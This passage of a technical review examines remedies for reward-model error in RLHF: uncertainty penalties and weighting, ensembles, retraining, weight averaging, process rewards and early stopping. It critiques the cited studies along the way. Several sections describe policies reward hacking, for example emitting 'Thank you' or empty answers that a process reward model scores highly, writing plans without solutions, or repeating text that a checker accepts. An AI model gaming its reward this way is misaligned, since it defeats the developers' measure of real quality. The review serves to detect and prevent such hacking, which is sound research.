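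| Plain mean | 10.0 | 12 |
| Minimum | 10.8 | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 10.8 | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 10.8 | 13 |

No rule did significantly better than the plain mean, but the best three each got one more problem right. Only about 3% of the generator's attempts were correct, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. For those three rules, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the mean runs from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points. The audit therefore can't rule out that one of these rules selects 40% more correct answers than the mean.

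The same data provide clearer evidence that averaging helps. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 points more often than using a single judge did on average (interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the selected answer's quality by less. Covariance weighting was the only alternative that did not overstate quality more than the plain mean. Repeating the comparison with several hundred test problems and a generator that solves 30% to 50% of them would test the rules much better.

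The audit covers selection from a fixed set of answers. It doesn't test policy training, where weighting can also change how far the policy moves.

### Correct answers that look unusual

Reward models can also disagree about a response because it is good in a way their training data don't cover. For example, a group might contain three ordinary answers and one correct answer that uses an unfamiliar method. Each answer's score might equal its true reward, even though the reward models disagree about the unfamiliar answer.

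| Answer | Score | Variance | Score minus mean | Minus mean after penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Inverse-variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weak | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1.14 |
| Ordinary, middling | 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Ordinary, good | 6 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.86 |
| Unfamiliar, best | 9 | 9 | +3 | 0 | +0.43 |

Plain training strongly reinforces the best answer. The penalty lowers that answer's reward from 9 to 4.5, which is the group's new average, so the update no longer reinforces it. Inverse-variance weighting still reinforces it, but only half as strongly as it reinforces the ordinary answer that scores 6.

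Uncertainty weighting does the most harm when the better answer is both unfamiliar and rare. Suppose the policy gives such an answer 1% of the time, the answer's reward is 1 point higher than the usual answer's, and each update adds 0.01 times the reward to every response's log-probability. After 500 updates, the policy gives the better answer 60% of the time. If weighting shrinks the difference in reward to a quarter, the policy gives it only 3.4% of the time after 500 updates and needs 2,000 to reach 60%. If the reward model is frozen, the answer's reward stays discounted throughout the run, however often the policy produces it.

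In robot control, Gao, Lai and colleagues similarly warn that too large a penalty in their pessimistic critic can make a better but untried action look worse than a familiar one.

How often this happens depends on whether uncertain responses are usually bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested this with two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the random seed controlling the order of their data, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and the gold model's reward was −0.05. They trained a second policy to write responses that one reward model scored highly and the other poorly. On those responses, the correlation was −0.70.

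A penalty would therefore mostly add noise at the start of a run and become useful once the policy had found responses that fool one of the models. The second correlation may overstate how useful it becomes, because Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol both for the gap between the two scores and for one score minus a multiple of the other. If −0.70 refers to the score minus a multiple of the other, it partly reflects the other reward model giving bad answers low scores. A low correlation with quality also doesn't rule out a higher correlation with reward error, which a penalty is meant to reduce.

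There is also evidence that penalising unusual answers can work well. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal activations on typical responses. They used the network's error on a new response as the measure of uncertainty and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward. A 3-billion-parameter policy generated up to 512 answers per problem, and the table shows how often the answer selected from all 512 was correct.

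| Selection by | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | BigBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus uncertainty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Lowest uncertainty, ignoring the reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. This is as much evidence of the reward model's weakness as of the penalty's value. Typical answers also had an advantage because the prompts required a particular format for the final answer, and a wrong answer that Yu and colleagues examine in detail also broke that format. The benchmarks included few problems that only an unusual method solves, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much a penalty on atypical answers would reduce accuracy on such problems. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, which limits how far the whole distribution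 of selected responses can move, for blocking better answers that are slightly unusual.

A developer can check for lost signal using prompts where an exact check or a strong judge finds only one or two correct responses in a group. If the correct responses get lower average weights than the wrong ones, weighting is suppressing the examples the policy most needs. One remedy is to penalize a response only when reward-model disagreement on it is well above the range seen under the starting policy. Bukharin and colleagues use a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations above the average to identify adversarial responses, and a developer could use the same threshold to decide when to apply a penalty.

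### Cautious training followed by reward hacking

Another form of caution is keeping the policy close to its starting point. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that more caution in a first stage of training led to more reward hacking in a second. The method doesn't use uncertainty weighting, but the result gives reason to doubt that combining several kinds of caution always adds protection.

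They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, on a fixed set of comparisons using Direct Preference Optimization. They produced three policies by setting $\beta$, the coefficient that controls how strongly this method keeps the policy close to its starting point, to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained all three policies by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. The reward was the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

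The measure of damage divides each reward by the size of its initial value, then subtracts the true reward from the proxy reward. It sums only the positive gaps over the run.

| $\beta$ in the first stage | Accumulated damage | Mean disagreement in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

According to Sahoo and colleagues, the trend arises because a high $\beta$ makes the policy's output less varied, the reward models disagree more about this narrow range of responses, and the second stage exploits the disagreement.

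The paper's measurements support only part of this explanation. Disagreement rose with $\beta$, but the entropy of the three policies after the first stage was almost identical, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most cautious policy became slightly more varied in the second stage. The responses of the more cautious policies were also closer to the reward models' training data, not further away. The paper's proposition is that entropy never rises with $\beta$, but its proof leads to the opposite conclusion, that entropy never falls.

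A more serious problem is that the damage measure divides by the initial reward, adding only about $10^{-7}$ to avoid dividing by zero. For the lowest $\beta$, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A first batch with no correct answers and a later one with about 36% would produce a gap of this size. If that happened, every later batch with a correct answer would count as zero damage, whatever happened to the proxy reward. That alone might explain why the least cautious policy appears to be the safest. By Sahoo and colleagues' definition, a negative gap means that true performance grew faster than the proxy, relative to where each started, yet they interpret the mostly negative gaps as a sign that the proxy overestimates true performance.

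The second stage also had its own penalty for moving away from its starting policy, with a coefficient proportional to $\beta$. The three runs therefore differed in both stages, so the experiment can't show that the first stage caused the result. Three values of $\beta$ are also too few to establish a trend. Three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order one time in six, so the reported significance level of $p < 0.05$ can't be right for a rank correlation. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they used only three values and one model family.

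The general worry is still reasonable. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which may not be near the responses that raters compared. If those responses came from other models, a policy can stay close to its starting point and still write text unlike the reward model's training data. A developer can check for this before the second stage by comparing the reward models' disagreement on the starting policy's responses with their disagreement on held-out preference data. A convincing test of the paradox would use the same penalty in the second stage for all policies, repeat each run with several seeds, and plot proxy reward and accuracy separately.

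### Confident errors and frozen estimates

A reward with an uncertainty penalty is still a fixed function that the policy can exploit. The penalty blocks errors with high estimated uncertainty, so training can shift to errors with low estimated uncertainty. In the next example, the reward models overrate two bad answers that compete with a good one. The models disagree about one of the bad answers and agree about the other.

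| Answer | True reward | Mean score | Variance | Score minus mean | Penalised reward, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Inverse-variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | −1.33 | 4.9 | −2.65 |
| Bad, models disagree | 2 | 8 | 8 | +1.67 | 4.0 | +0.31 |
| Bad, models agree | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | −0.33 | 5.9 | +2.35 |

Plain training favours the bad answer that scores 8. The penalty puts the other bad answer first instead, and the true reward of the top answer is still 2. Inverse-variance weighting does more harm here than the penalty. It strongly encourages the second bad answer, which has a low uncertainty estimate and which plain training would mildly discourage. It also discourages the good answer twice as strongly as plain training does.

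No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a policy trained with a frozen uncertainty estimate moves towards responses that are wrong and confidently scored. The closest evidence comes from Coste and colleagues, whose variance penalty limited the rise in disagreement among five reward models but, without a KL penalty, did not fully prevent overoptimization. The policy may have moved on to errors that all five models shared, or the penalty may have been too small to offset the errors they disagreed about. Telling these explanations apart would require data on disagreement and error for individual responses, but Coste and colleagues report averages over each run.

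Yu and colleagues found that an estimator can become overconfident when the network that reproduces the reward model's activations is made larger. The larger versions they tested had about half the loss of the smaller ones on typical responses (0.13, compared with 0.24 to 0.28). But with 512 candidates, selection was correct 78.4% to 80.2% of the time with the larger versions and 81.3% to 82.2% with the smaller ones, so choosing the estimator with the lowest loss would have made selection less accurate. The larger networks had apparently learned to reproduce the activations for unfamiliar responses as well, so the error no longer indicated that a response was unusual.

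Updating the uncertainty estimate during training doesn't necessarily help. In the method of Gao, Lai and colleagues, the critic's uncertainty falls as it learns. It falls more slowly where predictions are far from their targets, which is meant to prevent it from getting too low too early. But those targets include the critic's own predictions. If the critic matches overestimated targets, its measured error is small and its uncertainty falls, even though its values are too high.

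The most encouraging result comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), which measured how reliable a frozen judge remained during training. The judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter language model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and this probability is the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the judge with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO for 100 steps on competition mathematics.

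Over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. The underlying language model's ordinary output probabilities, calibrated the same way, differed by 14.1 points. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the correct answers were used as the reward. The gap between the judge's rewards and actual correctness stayed stable during the run.

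The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed at the start. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Even a well-calibrated judge would show some of this gap, because they chose the problems for their low success rate. Still, the reward was least reliable on the problems with the most left to learn. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% when it trained on correct answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

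These results cover one judge, which the researchers' own company built, and 100 training steps. Exploits in other runs appeared after several hundred steps. The experiment also doesn't use the probability to penalise or weight a separate reward. It therefore shows that a frozen estimate can stay accurate for a while, but not that it would stay accurate when the policy can gain reward by exploiting its errors.

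A confident error is hard to see in the usual training curves because both the proxy reward and the estimated uncertainty look normal. The late-run test of the uncertainty estimate can reveal it if the developer focuses on responses with high scores and low uncertainty. In a sound run, raters should agree with the reward model on these responses at least as often as they did at the start. If they agree less often, a larger $\lambda$ won't help, because the penalty on these responses is close to zero.

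Recalibration needs few new labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about a hundred were enough for their judge. It corrects probabilities that have become too high overall, but a two-parameter fit gives the same corrected probability to all answers with the same raw probability. If a good answer and an exploit both start at 0.9, recalibration may lower both to 0.7.

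## Choosing between weighting and other remedies

Uncertainty penalties and weights limit how far the reward model's errors move the policy, but they don't correct those errors. They also take memory and compute. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that ten separate reward models of 2 billion parameters need about 90 GB of storage, while ten heads on a shared backbone need 9.34 GB. However, the shared-backbone version can't detect errors that come from the backbone. A developer could instead put the same effort into reducing the errors, or into ending the run before they do much harm.

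### Collecting comparisons during training

More preference data makes a reward model more accurate, but Aouad and colleagues found that accuracy improves very slowly with more comparisons from a fixed source. Comparisons of the current policy's responses help more because they cover the text that the reward model will score next.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that collects comparisons throughout training. After each batch of 64 prompts, it makes a small update to both the reward model and the policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. It chooses which two responses to compare using uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of reward heads. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched ordinary offline training with 200,000.

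Here an unfamiliar response can be chosen for labelling, whereas weighting would only reduce its influence. It is less clear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed to the tenfold saving, which also reflects the fresh data and a change to the policy update that stopped performance from collapsing. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from choosing comparisons by disagreement. The tenfold result also relied on a simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same simulation judged the final policies, so the result doesn't reveal the simulation's own errors.

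### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also retrain the reward model in rounds, which is simpler to run. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds. In each round they collected 1,000 comparisons of the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the main reward models 70 million and the gold model 7 billion.

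In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive there, even when the reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. The first reward model was also trained on 1,000, so the improvement came from where the comparisons were collected rather than their number. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Combining the reward models from different rounds added little over using the newest one, although ensembles did better with 160-million-parameter reward models.

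Restarting the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies carried over from an earlier round often failed to recover from overoptimization. Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

New labels are the main cost, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid it. They retrain on the original comparisons but give each pair a weight based on how likely the current policy $\pi$ is to write the two responses:

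$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

On Reddit summaries, with three seeds, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%.

The weights probably explain little of the gain over plain PPO. They vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.90, so the new reward model is trained on nearly the same data as the old one. The method also moves the anchor of the KL penalty to the latest policy. In single runs, plain PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the anchor moved reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The four-point difference between the last two could come from the weights or from switching to a second reward model with somewhat different errors.

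*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes another way to retrain the reward model without new labels. The reward model scores the policy's responses, drops the ambiguous ones and learns from the rest as positive and negative examples. This could help it tell good responses from bad ones, but a response that it confidently overrates becomes a positive example.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that, even with outside labels, a policy and its evaluator can settle into a new and less visible form of reward hacking. The scores alone won't reveal it. In *CoRe* (2026), which trains video generators, the gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew under a fixed reward model but stayed near zero when the reward model was trained alongside the generator. A reward model that can't tell good videos from bad would also produce a gap near zero.

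A corrected reward may also work only for training runs of a certain length. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that performance in a simulated glucose-monitoring task deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used, although longer training helped in a pandemic simulation. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair.

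### Averaging the weights of reward models

An ensemble has to run every member on every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the members' parameters $\phi_i$ instead:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

The developer still trains $M$ reward models but scores responses with only one. All $M$ must start from the same pretrained model, because the parameters of separately pretrained networks don't correspond. This rules out varying the pretraining, which helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

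Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer network to explain the benefit of averaging reward models' parameters. If a training run learns some feature with probability $p$, the feature's influence is proportional to $p$ when the developer averages the models' scores and to $p^2$ when the developer averages their parameters. A feature that 90% of runs learn then outweighs one that 20% learn by about 20 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 for averaged scores. Averaging parameters therefore reduces the influence of quirks specific to single runs, but it doesn't reduce a preference for long summaries that every run learns. It also produces a single model, so the developer can't estimate uncertainty from disagreement between members without running the separate models too.

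In WARM's summarization tests, a judge preferred the policy trained with an average of six reward models 79.4% of the time over one trained with the best single model. The judge was the same large language model that had labelled the training comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed the eventual collapse in performance but did not raise the peak. WARM also beat ordinary ensembles, but only those with two members.

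### AgentPRM: reward up, success down

Process reward models score individual steps, which gives the policy more feedback per response but also more scores to exploit. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained one for ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The method, AgentPRM, has three stages. First, the current policy plays thousands of games. Next, the software records the average outcome of the games that passed through each action in each situation, and the process reward model learns to predict that average. Finally, the policy trains on pairs of actions ranked by the process reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The policy and the process reward model each had 3 billion parameters.

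With a process reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the success rate peaked at 82% and fell to 70% after step 400, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this with an ensemble whose members were trained on different parts of the data, but every member's score rose, so their average couldn't reveal the decline. Choudhury doesn't report how much the members disagreed, so a variance penalty might still have helped.

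Choudhury also trained process reward models on 70,000 rollouts. The published curves for those runs compare two training losses, which performed about equally well, but they show only the success rate. Without the process reward, readers can't tell whether seven times the data prevented the divergence. The main results don't settle this either, because the set-up gives 10,000 rollouts per round and a later table attributes the same success rates to 70,000.

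Another experiment gives better evidence that 10,000 rollouts made the reward noisy. With that many rollouts, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury then mixed in the estimated advantage of a reference policy, learned from 70,000 of that policy's own games, and the success rate rose steadily to 82%.

Retraining the reward model helped more than the ensemble did. Over three rounds of new rollouts and new process reward models, success on 134 unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. The last gain was only three games. Each round also added policy training, but success had levelled off within each round before the new reward model was introduced.

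### "Stop Summation": step rewards and exact checks

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such failures in how training combines step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest of those rewards instead. In this invented example, a solution begins with sensible planning and then goes wrong.

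| Step | Process reward | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the solution | +0.9 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Sets up the equation | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Makes a calculation error | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| States the answer | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

The sum encourages planning although the solution fails, and a policy can raise it by adding more steps that score well. The minimum discourages everything up to the worst step and ignores what follows. To implement it, Cheng and colleagues replace each reward $r_i$ with

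$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and leave the rest of the code alone. At their setting of $T = 0.1$, nearly all the weight in the example falls on the calculation error.

They trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, runs collapsed at step 25, and the policy learned to write plans without solving anything. Exact checks on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. With the minimum, training on process rewards alone stayed stable for over 200 steps, but reward hacking began around step 270, when the policy wrote "Thank you" or nothing at all and the process reward model scored this highly. That reward model had the best published score on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution.

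Combining the minimum with exact checks on about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and produced the highest averages on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | Process rewards only (%) | Exact checks on all problems (%) | Process rewards, exact checks on a tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
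| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks, because 4.5 points of the combined method's 5-point lead over exact checks alone come from a single 40-problem competition, where the combined method solved 33 problems and exact checks solved 24. The gains for the other two models are spread more evenly. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates them somewhat for every method.

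Exact checks take almost no compute once a developer has reference answers or tests, but they can fail too. In one run with doubled process rewards, the checker began to accept long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating those responses as wrong didn't help much, because the policy began producing kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

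Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about process rewards in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. They are often better than whole-response rewards for choosing among finished solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and good step labels are expensive.

### Stopping early

Stopping training early requires a held-out score but no change to the reward. In the simulations in *EvalStop*, stopping every run at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off ended only 38% of the runs with reward hacking, along with 25% of the healthy ones. Stopping after two consecutive falls in the held-out score ended 99% of the runs with reward hacking, although the simulated curves were designed to decline cleanly.

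The rule saved more compute when evaluations were more frequent. It saved 24% with an evaluation after every 5% of the planned run, but less than 1% with one after every 30%, because a run that peaks about two thirds of the way through usually ends before two declines can be recorded.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* used a detector of unusual internal activations to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above one trained with a KL penalty. Stopping preserves the best policy that a reward model has produced so far, but improving on that policy requires a better reward.

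### What the large laboratories have published

The work cited here does not show whether any large laboratory weights policy updates by reward uncertainty in production. Google DeepMind produced both WARM, which gives up the disagreement signal, and the online method of Asghari and colleagues, which uses uncertainty to choose comparisons. Both are research experiments and do not establish how Google trains the models it releases. Wolf and colleagues describe repeated reward-model retraining as widespread in industry. According to Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's report on its R1 model lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

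### A fair test of weighting

Recent results make uncertainty weighting worth testing carefully. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) weights each criterion in a grading rubric by the uncertainty of the judge's verdict on it. After training on 2,000 prompts, GLM 4 9B scored 50.0% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, compared with 33.3% when all criteria counted equally. These weights change the reward itself, so the policy may have improved because the criteria that are easy to judge were also the useful ones. Weighting whole responses needs its own test, with four arms to distinguish the possible explanations.

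| Arm | Reward | Weight on each response | Comparison with the arm above isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ensemble mean | None | – |
| 2 | Ensemble mean | The average weight, for every response | Smaller steps |
| 3 | Ensemble mean | The real weights, shuffled between responses | Uneven weights |
| 4 | Ensemble mean | The real weights | Information in the uncertainty estimate |

All four arms should use the same reward models. A fifth arm with a single reward model would show how much averaging contributes. Each arm should also get the same number of attempts at tuning its learning rate and KL coefficient.

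The second arm may not shrink the steps as intended, because the widely used Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels a constant factor. The developer should therefore record the KL divergence that each run reaches and compare gold rewards at equal divergence. This matters because, in the ablation by Ackermann and colleagues, moving the KL anchor alone produced about two thirds of their method's gain.

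Every seed should use a newly trained ensemble, shared by all arms, because the theory behind weighting concerns differences between reward models. The evaluator should come from a different model family and should not have labelled the training data.

The results should include both average quality and the share of runs that end below the starting policy. RAPO's published results include only that share, which takes many runs to measure. Eight runs without a failure are compatible with a true risk of 31%, and distinguishing a risk of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs per arm. Detecting a difference in average quality as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about 17 runs per arm. With a small budget, a developer can publish every run's final score so that readers see the spread as well as the mean.

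### A short decision procedure

1. **Find out whether exact checks exist for some of the prompts.** If they do, use them there, even if they cover only a tenth of the data, and keep the learned reward for the rest. Read a sample of the accepted responses at each evaluation, looking for repetition and unusual length.

2. **Measure whether disagreement predicts error.** Run the late-run check of the uncertainty estimate on several hundred newly rated pairs. If the reward model is clearly less accurate on the pairs with more disagreement, try a penalty when the uncertain scores are mostly too high, and weighting when they err in both directions. If disagreement doesn't predict error, use the plain mean or a weight-averaged model and spend the remaining budget on labels. Shared errors call for labels in either case.

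3. **Compare the planned run with earlier ones.** If it will end before the KL divergence at which the held-out score peaked last time, a frozen reward model and a stopping rule are probably enough. For a longer run, schedule retraining on the current policy's responses, pool the old and new comparisons, and restart the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model. Repeat the second step after each retraining, because a new reward model may be uncertain about different responses.
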